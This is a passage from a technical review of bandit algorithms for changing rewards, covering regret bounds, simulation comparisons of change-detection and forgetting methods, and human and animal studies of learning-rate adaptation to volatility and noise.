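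AdSwitch still restarts after changes that don't affect which arm the agent should choose, such as a poor arm becoming slightly less poor. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count only S, the number of times a different arm becomes the best. Their algorithm, ArmSwitch, has regret of order at most √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, without requiring S in advance. EXP3.S has a similar bound but does require S in advance.

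Ignoring the other changes makes it harder to compare arms. Suppose two arms both pay 1 on odd trials and 0 on even trials. An agent that pulls them in turn would see one arm that always pays and one that never does. ArmSwitch therefore picks among the arms at random and compares their total rewards over the same period, corrected for how likely it was to pull each one. It removes an arm if another did clearly better over some period when both were in use. The best arm of a stretch should not be removed during that stretch. If no arm is left, the best arm has almost certainly changed, and the agent restarts.

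Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, also ignore changes of the best arm that lose little reward. They call an arm unsafe once, over some period of n trials, always pulling it would have earned at least √(Kn) less expected reward than pulling the best arm on each trial. A significant shift happens when every arm has become unsafe since the last such shift.

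Suppose arm A's expected reward stays at 0.8 while arm B's rises from 0.2 to 0.9. B is already unsafe because of its poor start, so the shift becomes significant once A is unsafe too. Choosing A now loses 0.1 expected reward per trial, and A becomes unsafe after about 200 trials, when the loss reaches √(2 × 200) = 20. If B falls back after 150 trials, no significant shift has occurred, although the best arm has changed twice. An agent that stayed with A would have lost only 15 expected rewards. If the arms instead swap 0.8 and 0.2, the shift becomes significant after about six trials.

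Their algorithm, META, also removes arms that do worse than others. To test the removed arms again, it schedules replays, short runs of the same procedure that start with all arms. A replay of m trials can reveal differences between arms of about 1/√m, and META starts one with probability 1/√(mt) on each trial, where t is the time since the last restart. When 10,000 trials have passed since a restart, a replay of 64 trials starts about once every 800 trials.

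META's regret is at most C(ln T)³ times the sum of √(Kn) over all stretches between significant shifts, where n is the length of a stretch and C is a constant. META needs no advance knowledge of the changes. The bound also covers tasks with drift and a limited variation budget. But even with C = 1, two arms and no shifts, the bound for 100,000 trials is about 680,000, far more than an agent could lose. Suk and Kpotufe mention a tighter version, which would give about 13,400 before multiplying by its constant.

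### MASTER and why its tests stay silent

Wei and Luo's algorithm MASTER (2021) is more general. It needs no advance knowledge of the changes and works with many learning algorithms, including some for tasks more complex than bandits. As Gerogiannis and colleagues describe it, MASTER divides the run into blocks and, within each block, randomly schedules overlapping copies of a stationary algorithm that run for different lengths of time. If the stationary algorithm's regret per trial over t trials shrinks as 1/√t, a block of 1,024 trials contains one copy that spans the block and on average two copies of 256 trials, eight of 16 trials and 32 of a single trial. On each trial, the shortest scheduled copy chooses the arm, and the others pause. Short copies start without records, so they may try arms that the longer ones have stopped choosing.

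Each copy also gives an optimistic estimate of the best average reward available, much like UCB's highest index. MASTER uses these estimates in two tests. The first test runs when a copy ends and signals a change if the copy's average reward was far above the lowest estimate in the block so far, which suggests that some arm has improved. The second runs on every trial and signals a change if rewards in the block have fallen far short of the estimates.

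Gerogiannis and colleagues show that these tests cannot signal a change in runs of ordinary length. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever find a difference greater than 1. For a copy of length m, the first test requires a difference of at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(m)

where ρ(m) is the regret per trial that the stationary algorithm guarantees over m trials. This requirement is lowest for a copy that lasts the whole run. MASTER's theory assumes that ρ(T) is at least 1/√T, and δ is less than 1, so the required difference is always more than 54(log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T. For T = 100,000, that is about 35. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion trials. With the form of ρ that Wei and Luo use for bandits, a task with two arms needs 143 billion.

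Even these run lengths are long enough only for the most extreme case, in which a copy earns 1 on every trial after an estimate of 0. If the difference can be at most 0.1, the general figure rises from 1.24 billion to about 313 billion.

Gerogiannis and colleagues apply their figures to both tests, but in their proof they calculate the run length at which both could signal a change. The second test requires a difference only a third as large, so the same calculation rules out a signal from it only up to about 80 million trials in general and about 9 billion for two arms. Both limits are still far above the 100,000 trials of their simulations, in which MASTER never signaled a change.

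When MASTER raises no alarms, it amounts to restarting at random times while keeping some earlier records. Its regret guarantee is also uninformative at these lengths. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the bound exceeds the number of trials for all runs of up to about 400 trillion trials. For 100,000 trials, the bound is about 270 million expected rewards.

None of this contradicts Wei and Luo's theorem, which describes how regret grows in extremely long runs. The problem is that MASTER's constants are so large, and the GLR test has the same problem to a lesser degree. For their simulations, Huang and colleagues lowered the GLR threshold to about a quarter of its theoretical value but ran MASTER with its original settings. MASTER's requirements would have to fall to about a twelfth of their current size before even the second test could signal a change in 100,000 trials, and the comparison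 doesn't show how well MASTER would do with requirements that low.

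## What side-by-side comparisons of algorithms found

Most guarantees for these algorithms are too loose at ordinary run lengths to show which is better, so researchers compare them in simulations. They run each algorithm many times on the same kind of changing task and average its regret.

### Five arms, 100,000 trials and six rates of change

Huang and colleagues ran one of the largest of these comparisons to test their detection augmented bandits (DAB), which combine a stationary algorithm with a change detector. Each run had five arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and 100,000 trials. Every trial had the same small chance of being a change point, and each change was between 0.1 and 0.4 in size. They did 2,000 runs at each of six rates of change. The table gives the average regret of eight of the 19 algorithms they compared, by the average number of changes per run. The two DAB versions use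 the GLR test, one in its form for rewards of 0 or 1 and the other in its form for normally distributed noise.

| Algorithm | 3,160 changes | 1,000 | 316 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17,044 | 15,089 | 13,877 | 12,635 | 10,769 | 7,563 |
| klUCB | 19,556 | 17,784 | 16,292 | 14,626 | 12,181 | 8,541 |
| CUSUM-klUCB | 23,309 | 19,029 | 14,294 | 10,120 | 6,923 | 4,455 |
| M-klUCB | 23,635 | 18,187 | 12,343 | 7,890 | 5,157 | 3,513 |
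| MASTER | 16,481 | 15,466 | 14,764 | 14,121 | 13,555 | 13,289 |
| GLR-klUCB | 13,334 | 9,490 | 6,225 | 3,682 | 1,983 | 976 |
| DAB, klUCB with GLR (0 or 1) | 13,247 | 9,429 | 6,191 | 3,671 | 1,981 | 972 |
| DAB, UCB with GLR (normal) | 12,808 | 10,477 | 8,199 | 5,854 | 3,688 | 2,045 |

With about ten changes, the best DAB version lost 972 expected rewards, or about 0.01 per trial. GLR-klUCB lost 976, a difference well within chance because each average has a standard error of about 9. Plain UCB lost almost eight times as much as the best DAB version. The advantage over plain UCB shrinks as changes become more frequent, and with 3,160 changes the best algorithm lost only a quarter less than UCB.

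UCB did better than klUCB at every rate of change, although klUCB is better when rewards are fixed. Huang and colleagues explain that UCB pulls poor arms more often, which wastes reward on a stationary task but lets the agent notice sooner when a poor arm has improved. For the same reason, DAB with UCB was the best of all at the fastest rate of change. DAB with klUCB was the best at the other five rates.

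CUSUM-klUCB and M-klUCB lost more reward than plain UCB when changes were frequent, although both use advance knowledge of how much the task changes. A likely reason is forced exploration, which makes the agent cycle through the arms on some trials. When Besson and colleagues tested the same two algorithms, they forced exploration on a share √(KN ln T / T) of trials, where K is the number of arms, N the number of changes and T the number of trials. For this task, that share would be 43% with 316 changes and 76% with 1,000, and the formula exceeds 100% with 3,160.

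MASTER's regret hardly depended on the rate of change, as one would expect of an algorithm whose tests never raise an alarm. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* that an error in MASTER's regret analysis invalidates the published proof. They cite *DARLING* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, for the error, and now compare MASTER with their own method only in simulations.

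### What the detectors caught and missed

When the rewards changed 3,160 times, on average every 32 trials, the DAB versions detected 1.9% to 5.7% of the changes. The version with the lowest regret raised 106 alarms per run, about one for every 30 changes. The version with the most alarms, 180 per run, had about 1,100 more regret. Alarms this rare can't do much more than make the agent discard its records every thousand trials or so, but that stops it from averaging over the whole run.

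Restarting at random times would also do this, so comparing against random restarts is a good way to check whether the alarms help. In the earlier study of MASTER, Gerogiannis and colleagues included an agent that restarted randomly, at a rate based on advance knowledge of the changes. The algorithms with detectors did better than this agent, so their alarms probably carried some information about when to restart.

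In runs with about ten changes, klUCB with the GLR test for rewards of 0 or 1 detected 80% of the changes and had a regret of 972. UCB with the same test detected 88.5% but had about twice the regret, 2,030. UCB pulled poor arms more often, which gave the detector more data from those arms but lost reward throughout the run.

The agent took about 25 trials on average to detect a change, not counting the changes it missed. In the runs with ten changes, the klUCB version detected 7.7 on average, so delays took up about 190 trials. Even if the agent had lost a full reward on each of these trials, delays would explain only a fifth of its regret. The rest must come from missed changes, exploration and relearning. When changes were rare, about two changes in a row went undetected on average after a missed change before the next alarm. With a change every 32 trials, that average was between 17 and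 54.

A delay of 25 trials is possible only because the detector saw every reward, including those from the arm the agent was using. In one experiment, Gerogiannis and colleagues gave the detector only the rewards from forced pulls. The task was more complex, with arms that have numerical features, and had about nine changes in 50,000 trials. The average delay was 1,624 trials. Letting the agent choose which arms to check, favoring those whose rewards most strongly suggested a change, cut the delay to 1,030 trials and raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3, but regret stayed about the same (3,055 before and 3,083 after). In runs of a million trials, the same rule more than halved the delay and reduced regret by 13%.

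### Forgetting against detection

The comparison by Huang and colleagues includes no forgetting rule, so it can't show whether detecting changes is better than discounting old rewards. Besson and colleagues compared the two approaches. They built nearly all the algorithms on klUCB, so most differences come from how the algorithms adapt. They tested the algorithms on two tasks with three arms and four evenly spaced changes. In task 1 one arm changed at a time, and in task 2 all three changed together. They also generated thousands of random tasks with five arms, 20,000 trials and up to six change points, where each change was between 0.05 and 0.3.

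| Algorithm | Task 1, 100,000 trials | Task 2, 100,000 trials | Random tasks | Random tasks, a tenth of the forced exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB told when changes happen | 114 | 127 | – | – |
| Plain klUCB | 4,769 | 2,425 | 515 | 515 |
| Sliding-window klUCB | 1,269 | 1,258 | 826 | 826 |
| Discounted klUCB | 1,731 | 1,787 | 1,022 | 1,022 |
| EXP3.S | 2,125 | 1,587 | 1,083 | 1,083 |
| CUSUM-klUCB | 2,018 | 1,270 | 973 | 347 |
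| M-klUCB | 1,811 | 7,726 | 1,070 | 415 |
| GLR-klUCB | 1,420 | 989 | 611 | 252 |

The sliding window was best on fixed task 1 and GLR-klUCB was best on fixed task 2. The window had an advantage because its length is set using the number of changes, which GLR-klUCB doesn't need to know. Even the better of the two lost about ten times as much as the agent that was told when the changes happened. That agent still had to relearn the arms after each change, so not knowing the timing accounts for roughly nine tenths of the better algorithm's loss on these tasks.

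The older detectors were sensitive to their settings. On task 1, CUSUM-klUCB restarted 28.5 times on average, although there were only four changes. On task 2, M-klUCB raised less than one alarm every two runs and lost three times as much as plain klUCB. With a shorter detection window, it raised none and did even worse. Each of these detectors also had similar results with both of its settings on at least one task, so testing on that task alone would not have revealed the problem.

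On the random tasks, plain klUCB did better than every algorithm designed for changing rewards when those algorithms used the recommended settings. Besson and colleagues suggest that the best arm never changed in some of these tasks, so the extra exploration brought no benefit. When they cut forced exploration to a tenth, all three detection algorithms did better than klUCB. This comparison favors the detection algorithms, however, because Besson and colleagues adjusted the exploration of those algorithms on the random tasks themselves but left the windows and discount factors of the forgetting rules at their theoretical values. A longer window might also have helped the sliding-window rule.

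### Drift

These tasks all have abrupt changes, which the detectors are designed to find. Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) also compared the two approaches under drift, in tasks where hidden weights determine the reward of every arm and take a small random step on each trial. Their algorithm, DAL, combines a stationary algorithm with the GLR test. They tested it against WeightUCB, a discounting rule, which they supplied with the true amount of change in each run.

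DAL did much better than WeightUCB when the drift was slow. At the slowest speeds, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one kind of task and 3.4 times in another. As the drift became faster, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three kinds of task and came within 3–4% of it in the third. Gerogiannis and colleagues think slow drift looks like no change over the agent's recent rewards, so a stationary algorithm works well until the shifts add up and the detector restarts it. When drift is fast, the algorithm's estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence to restart it.

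Discounting wins only when the drift is quite fast. In the simplest of the three tasks, where rewards are a weighted sum of an arm's features, it came out ahead when the weights moved by up to 0.1 per trial while staying within a distance of 1 from zero. Steps of this size typically add up to a distance of 1 in about 140 trials. The four-armed random walk of Daw and colleagues drifts faster by the same measure, since its steps of 2.8 points add up to the long-run spread of 15.5 points in about 30 trials. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but this suggests that a forgetting rule suits the random walk better than a detector does.

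DAL also did well under drift in the same paper's main experiments, but the drift there was a single straight-line change from a starting value to a final one over 50,000 trials. Detectors have the advantage when drift is this slow.

### Baselines, tuning and who runs the test

Huang and colleagues include no agent that chooses at random, so their table shows that CUSUM-klUCB and M-klUCB did worse than UCB at the fastest rate of change, but not how they compare with an agent that learns nothing. If the five averages were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random agent would lose about 33,000 rewards in 100,000 trials, however often the arms changed. The two algorithms lost roughly 23,500 at the fastest rate, which would be about 70% of that.

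*Evaluating Performance of Bandit Algorithms in Non-stationary Contextual Environments*, a bachelor's thesis by Hu (2024), included random choice in its comparison. The tasks lasted 5,000 trials and had ten arms with known features. The value of these features either changed slowly or rose and fell periodically. Under slow change, LinUCB, a version of UCB that learns how features affect rewards, had a regret of only 4, compared with 151 for plain UCB and about 1,160 for random choice. Under periodic change, LinUCB had a regret of 1,913, worse than random choice at about 1,560. It had settled on an arm and kept choosing it after it became one of the worst. Plain UCB, which ignores the features, had a regret of only 614.

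Anyone can add such baselines with published software. SMPyBandits, a Python library, includes the main forgetting and detection algorithms, a function that generates random change points, and an agent that knows when the changes come. The user lists the arms' averages, the change points and the algorithms in one file and runs the comparison with a single command. The library also measures running time and memory use. According to its documentation, the algorithms with detectors are slower and need more memory. Besson and colleagues published the code for their own comparison separately, in Julia.

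The example in the SMPyBandits documentation seems to be the short version of task 2, with 5,000 trials. In the example, the best arm changes only once, although there are four change points. This probably helps explain why plain klUCB lost only 162 rewards on the short task, compared with 182 for the sliding window and about 207 for GLR-klUCB. AdSwitch, whose theoretical guarantee needs no advance knowledge of the changes, lost 1,418 in a version that Besson and colleagues had simplified to make it fast enough to run. This was no better than choosing at random, which would lose 1,367 based on the averages in the example.

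Unequal tuning is another problem. Huang and colleagues used half the forced exploration that Besson and colleagues recommend for GLR-klUCB, because this worked better in their DAB simulations. They ran the competing algorithms with the settings from the original papers. This is common, but it gives the new method an extra round of tuning on the test itself.

Most of these comparisons also come from researchers who designed one of the competing algorithms. Their results may still be right, but they have more reason to find good settings for their own algorithm than for the others. A fairer method is to tune every algorithm in the same way and then test them on new runs.

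### News and other recorded data

In *Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits for News Recommendations*, Daniëls and Goethals compared algorithms on a simulated week of a news site. About 135 articles were available at a time, and each stayed online for three days. Readers clicked on most articles less than 1% of the time, and interest generally declined as an article got older. Daniëls and Goethals tried every combination of settings for each algorithm on 15 runs, then tested the best combination on 100 new runs. The score was the number of clicks as a share of what an agent that knew all the click rates would get.

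In the version with more traffic, where the agent made two million recommendations of three articles each, plain UCB got 82% of the possible clicks. Adding a sliding window over all recommendations reduced this to 63%, and discounting reduced it to 54%. Thompson sampling fell further, from 78% to 34% with the window and to 28% with discounting. Both methods make the agent return to articles it has not shown recently, but an old article that few people clicked on is unlikely to have become popular.

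UCB improved to 87% when each article had its own window, and to 88% with the delta rule and a low starting estimate. Both methods keep old estimates of arms that are rarely chosen, which is a serious weakness in a reversal task but helps here because the arms mostly get worse.

With a tenth of the traffic, the algorithms had much less information about each article. The best one, which used the delta rule with a low starting estimate and always chose the articles with the highest estimates, got 71% of the possible clicks. The window over all recommendations now helped UCB slightly, raising its share from 58% to 60%, but one window per article still did better, with 66%.

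Chen also added abrupt and gradual changes to the simulations based on film ratings and shopping data. A well-chosen sliding window performed well under both, while discounted UCB again did poorly. But in Besson and colleagues' comparison, the discounted rule was sometimes better than the change detectors. They used klUCB's more precise bonus with the discounted rule, which may explain the difference.

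Real records are harder to use than simulations because they show only the result of the option that was chosen. If a site showed a reader one article, nobody knows whether the reader would have clicked on another. Researchers can estimate how each option's average reward changed over time and simulate rewards from these estimates. They can also replay the record, counting only the times the algorithm picks the option that was shown.

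Besson and colleagues describe an experiment by Seznec and colleagues, who compared algorithms on article click rates estimated from Yahoo front-page records. The comparison covered nine nights in May 2009, when most of the click rates were falling. GLR-klUCB, without forced exploration, had the lowest regret on all nine. An algorithm designed for rewards that only decrease did almost as well, and it didn't need to know the length of the run. EXP3.S did clearly worse because it kept trying poor articles at random.

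Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested DAL on nine data sets, including the Yahoo records, share prices, results of COVID-19 treatment trials, advertising clicks and measurements of processor speed. Averaged over 15 runs, DAL was the best or nearly the best on all of them. However, they compared it only with the methods that had done best in their simulations. For one of the advertising data sets, they used real click data but inserted the change points themselves, at random times.

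*NCCL-BOT* (2026) describes a system that tunes how processors in a computer cluster exchange data. Its designers ran a similar test, drawing rewards from a pool of recorded measurements and then swapping the good and bad settings, either all at once at step 50 or gradually between steps 35 and 65. They used discounting to handle the change.

### Choosing among language models

Companies that use several language models face a changing bandit problem when a provider alters a model or its price. *ParetoBandit* treats each request as a trial and each model as an arm. The test used 1,824 benchmark questions and three models, the most expensive of which cost about 530 times as much per request as the cheapest. Another language model had scored all three models' answers to every question in advance. Each run had a normal phase of 608 requests, a phase with a change, and a return to normal conditions.

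In one experiment, the quality score of the mid-priced model, Mistral-Large, dropped by about 18% while its price stayed the same. With a moderate budget, ParetoBandit reduced that model's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After the model recovered, its share rose only to 54% by the end of the run. The average quality score was 0.885 before the change and 0.863 after the recovery. ParetoBandit therefore moved away from the model more readily than it returned, as expected of an agent that sees only the answers of the models it uses. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives a memory of about 333 requests, and the last phase was less than twice that long.

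In another experiment, the most expensive model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, became almost free for the middle phase. After its price went back up, a version of ParetoBandit with forgetting but no spending control spent 5.5 times the tightest budget, because forgetting enlarges the exploration bonus and exploring an expensive model costs money. A version with neither forgetting nor spending control spent 1.09 times that budget, and the complete system spent 1.04 times.

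The paper also reports that tuning for a single goal usually selects a setting with no forgetting. The designer therefore chose the discount factor by balancing performance without changes against speed of adaptation, using questions that were not in the final test. The comparison did not include an algorithm with a change detector. The changes were artificial and the scores were fixed in advance. In real use, feedback would be noisy, often late, and missing for many requests.

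## How people and animals adjust their learning rate

These algorithms forget at a rate their designers chose, often knowing in advance how much the rewards would change. A person or an animal in a bandit task has to find a suitable learning rate from the rewards alone. Psychologists test how well they do this by varying the pattern of rewards and comparing the learner's reactions with those of an ideal learner.

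### The ideal rate for a drifting arm

For the four-armed random walk of Daw and colleagues, the ideal way to estimate the averages is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. For each arm, the agent keeps an estimate m of the current average and a variance w, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. When the arm gives a reward r, the agent calculates

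a = w / (w + s)

m := m + a(r − m)

w := (1 − a)w

where s is the variance of the noise in single rewards. The middle line is the delta rule, but the agent works out the learning rate a afresh on every pull. The rate is high if the agent's uncertainty is large compared with the noise.

Before the next trial the averages drift, so the agent adjusts its numbers for every arm, including those it didn't pull:

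m := λm + (1 − λ)θ

w := λ²w + v

Here v is the variance of the random step, λ is the decay and θ is the centre. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the same equations without the decay.

In the task of Daw and colleagues, s = 4² = 16, v = 2.8² = 7.84, λ = 0.9836 and θ = 50. If the agent pulls one arm on every trial, w settles at about 15.4, which gives a learning rate of 15.4/(15.4 + 16), or 0.49. Suppose the estimate is 60 and the arm pays 70. The estimate rises to 64.9 and w falls to 7.9. The decay then moves the estimate to 64.7, and the drift brings w back up to 15.4.

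Doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers the steady learning rate to 0.28, because each reward is a less reliable guide to the average. Doubling the standard deviation of the random step raises the rate to 0.73, because old rewards go out of date sooner. If both double, surprises become twice as large on average but the rate stays at 0.49. An agent therefore can't work out the right learning rate from the size of its surprises alone.

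The learning rate also depends on how long ago the agent last pulled the arm. After ten trials without a pull, w has grown to about 79, and the agent should use a learning rate of 0.83 for the next reward.

### Faster learning when reversals are frequent

The Kalman filter needs values for v and s, which participants usually don't know. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people can learn the volatility of a task while doing it.

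Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. Exactly one colour was correct on each trial, so either choice revealed which colour was correct and people had no need to explore. Each rectangle showed how many points it was worth if correct, and people often chose the less likely colour because it was worth more. In the stable phase, which lasted 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and the colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the volatile phase first.

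Behrens and colleagues fitted a delta rule to each person's choices in the later part of each phase and found higher learning rates in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91). They also built a Bayesian learner that estimates the reward probability, the volatility, and how readily the volatility itself changes. A run of surprising outcomes raises its estimate of volatility, which makes it learn faster. When they fitted the delta rule to this learner's choices, the fitted learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages.

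The Bayesian learner predicted 87% of people's choices, compared with 85% for a delta rule with one fitted learning rate per person and 86% for a delta rule with a separate rate for each phase. The margin is small, but the Bayesian learner had no learning parameters fitted to the data.

In a second experiment, Behrens and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 people doing a shorter version of the task. When an outcome appeared, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, was higher if the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility was higher. People who showed this effect more strongly also learned faster overall. But the difference in learning rates between the two phases was only a trend in the scanner, where each phase had 60 trials.

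Animals seem to adjust similarly. Soltani and Koechlin cite a study in which monkeys had higher learning rates in volatile conditions. In another study, a model better described the choices of foraging mice when its learning rate rose and fell with recent surprises.

### Mistaking noise for change

A learner can pass the test of Behrens and colleagues without estimating volatility. The Pearce-Hall rule, an old idea from psychology, moves the learning rate part of the way towards the size of the latest surprise. The rate goes up after a reversal, as it should. But when an agent's estimates are correct, the average size of a surprise is 0.32 for an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and 0.48 for an arm with probability 0.6. The rule therefore makes the agent learn faster from the second arm, although neither arm is changing and the agent should learn more slowly from the noisier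 one.

Behrens and colleagues could not have detected this, because they did not vary the noise separately. Piray and Daw (2021) point out that nobody can vary it separately with rewards of 0 or 1 from a single arm, since the arm's average fixes the variance. Earlier models that learn the volatility had the same gap, including Piray and Daw's own in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (2020).

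Their later paper argues that a learner has to infer volatility and noise together, because an error about one causes an opposite error about the other. The four combinations of variances from an experiment they ran afterwards show how large these errors can be. If an arm's average takes a random step on every trial and has no decay, the change from one reward to the next has a variance of v + 2s, from one step of drift and the noise in two rewards. Suppose one learner believes that s is always 16 and puts all other variation down to drift, while another believes that v is always 4 and puts the rest down to noise. If each judges only by the variance of these changes, they settle on the following learning rates:

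| Drift variance v | Noise variance s | Ideal rate | Learner blind to changes in noise | Learner blind to changes in volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 49 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 49 | 64 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

When the noise variance rises from 16 to 64 in a quiet task, the ideal rate falls from 0.39 to 0.22. The learner blind to noise sees the variance of the changes rise from 36 to 132, concludes that v is 100, and raises its rate to 0.88 when it should lower it.

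A learner can avoid both mistakes by looking at the order of the rewards. Noise affects only one reward, so an unusually high reward is usually followed by a lower one. A step of drift affects all later rewards, so rewards close together in time resemble each other. Piray and Daw's model uses this difference by running a Kalman filter for each of many guesses about v and s, and giving more weight to the guesses that predict the rewards well.

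They used the model to explain some old puzzles about rats, from experiments where the animals learned what a signal predicts but made no choices. Hall and Pearce taught rats that a tone comes before a moderate shock, then made the shock stronger. Rats learned about the stronger shock faster if, just before the change, they had heard the tone a few times without a shock. By contrast, when food stops following a light, animals take longer to stop expecting food if it had followed the light only half of the time than if it always had. In the model, a sudden break in a reliable pattern suggests volatility, while steady unreliability suggests noise.

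The most telling case involves damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. After experimenters changed the signals that rats had been trained on, healthy rats learned faster. Rats with the damage learned more slowly, as expected from the table for a learner that cannot detect volatility. But Piray and Daw chose these experiments after the results were known, so their success in explaining the results is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

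### Varying volatility and noise separately

Piray and Daw ran their own test in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (2024). An invisible bird dropped bags of coins, and 223 people moved a bucket to where they expected the next bag. The bird's movement produced the drift and the wind produced the noise, with the variances shown in the table. Because people made predictions instead of choosing between arms, their learning rate can be measured directly. If a bag lands 10 units from the bucket and the person then moves the bucket 4 units toward it, the rate is 0.4.

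On average, people learned faster when volatility was higher (t(222) = 5.6) and more slowly when noise was higher (t(222) = −6.4). But about 30% learned faster with more noise, and 35% learned more slowly with more volatility. Most people's learning rates were also above the ideal, especially when volatility was low.

Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the bird task with 2,532 people and found the same two effects. The average effect of volatility was only about a fifth of the standard deviation across people, and that of noise a little over two fifths. Using averages from an earlier sample as cut-offs, they found that 526 people clearly adjusted in both of the right directions, 349 looked blind to noise and 315 looked blind to volatility. More than half fitted none of these three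 types.

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, got a different result with a task closer to a bandit. Seventy people chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of varying size, in six blocks of 60 trials. Volatility and noise varied independently for wins and losses. After each choice, people could work out what the other shape would have given. Their fitted learning rates were higher when volatility was high (F(1,696) = 22.2). Noise had no overall effect (F(1,696) = 0.63), though more noise raised the rate when volatility was low.

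Pulcu and Browning ran a Bayesian learner on the same outcomes, and it adjusted to both volatility and noise. They then tried to make it behave like the participants. Removing its ability to track changes in noise made it learn much faster whenever noise was high, which did not match the participants. Making its estimates coarser worked better. The full learner spreads its belief over many possible levels of volatility and noise, whereas the coarsest version has only two levels of each, high and low. This version often mistook noise for volatility, and its learning rates resembled those of the participants. Pulcu and Browning propose that people respond to noise as they perceive it but perceive it poorly.

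However, this task was a weak test of whether people adapt to noise. Judging by the full Bayesian learner's F values (422 for volatility and 21.2 for noise), the right adjustment to noise was only about a quarter as large as the right adjustment to volatility. A modest error in people's estimates would be enough to hide an adjustment that small.

The instructions may also matter. The people in the bird task knew that the bird moved a little on every trial and that wind scattered the bags. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (Foucault, Weber and Hunt, 2025) suggests that Pulcu and Browning's participants, who had no such description, may have mistaken large surprises for sudden changes. More noise produces more large surprises, which would have raised their learning rates. The two explanations are compatible.

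Some people may be more prone to this mistake than others. When Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan tested 50 people on their three-patch task, those with high trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, had higher learning rates after rewards than the other participants in blocks with few reversals and medium or high noise. Their rates were about 0.25 above those that earned the most in simulations, and they earned less than the other participants in the noisiest of these blocks. With frequent reversals, the groups did not differ. Piray and Daw (2021) had proposed that anxious people underestimate noise and therefore mistake it for change.

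Fang and Piray's much larger sample partly supports this idea. Participants who seemed blind to noise scored higher on anxiety and depression than those who seemed blind to volatility. But across the whole sample, people with higher scores learned faster in general, and their response to noise did not differ significantly (P = 0.434).

### A learning rate for each place

In all these experiments the conditions come in blocks, so a person who learns faster in a volatile block may only be reacting to recent surprises, without having learned anything about the block. To test this, Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, mixed the conditions. Participants gambled in two casinos, each with its own pair of slot machines, and the computer picked one casino at random for each trial. In the stable casino, the machines paid off with probabilities of 0.8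 and 0.2, which did not change within a block. In the volatile casino, the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 and swapped every 16 to 24 visits.

In an experiment with 36 people, models with a separate learning rate for each casino described the choices better than models with a shared rate, including one whose shared rate varied with recent surprises. The estimated probability that people learned faster in the volatile casino was about 0.96 for both rewards and failures, and above 0.99 in a second experiment with 51 people. In a third experiment, the casinos became equally volatile without warning, and people still showed signs of using different rates. They seem to have remembered how fast to learn in each casino.

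Simoens and colleagues chose reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the volatile casino so that a good learner would earn about as much there as in the stable one. This also makes the volatile casino less noisy, because a failure there is nine times as likely from the worse machine as from the better one, compared with four times in the stable casino. An ideal learner would therefore react more strongly to a failure in the volatile casino even if the machines swapped equally often in both. So the experiments give good evidence that people can attach a learning rate to a place, but weaker evidence that they had learned how volatile the place was.

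The group's follow-up, *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, separated this slower learning about places from a fast adjustment within each block. Brain scans suggested that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, represents the learning rates for each place.

### Learning more from large surprises

Learning rates can also vary from one trial to the next. If rewards have a noise of 4 points and an arm suddenly gives 25 points less than expected, noise is very unlikely to be the cause. Where abrupt changes are possible, the agent should discard its old estimate and learn with a rate close to 1. If the average only drifts in small steps, it has no reason to learn faster than usual after such a surprise. Foucault and colleagues gave people both kinds of task and found that participants' learning rates rose steeply with the size of the surprise when changes were abrupt,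 and varied much less when the average drifted.

People often did not change their predictions after very small errors. Reviewers of *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* pointed out that in the task with abrupt changes, people adjusted their prediction on only about 20% of the trials with the smallest errors, compared with about 40% in the drifting task. An average learning rate of 0.1 can therefore mean that a person moves their prediction a tenth of the way toward each outcome, or that they usually leave it unchanged and sometimes move it a lot.

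Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, proposed rules that set the learning rate directly from the size of the surprise. In the simpler rule, the rate is the square of the surprise divided by 4κ, where κ differs between people. With κ = 0.25, a surprise of 0.2 gives a rate of 0.04 and a surprise of 0.8 gives a rate of 0.64. They prefer a more flexible formula that can also produce a constant rate, and they report a curved relationship between surprise and learning rate in people.

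With rewards of 0 or 1, the simpler rule biases the agent's estimates. An arm with a reward probability of 0.8 gives many small positive surprises and a few large negative ones, and the rule magnifies the large ones. The upward and downward changes balance when 0.8(1 − Q)³ = 0.2Q³, so the estimate Q hovers around 0.61 instead of 0.8. For an arm with a reward probability of 0.2, the estimate hovers around 0.39. The agent can still tell which arm is better, but it underestimates the better arm and overestimates the worse one.

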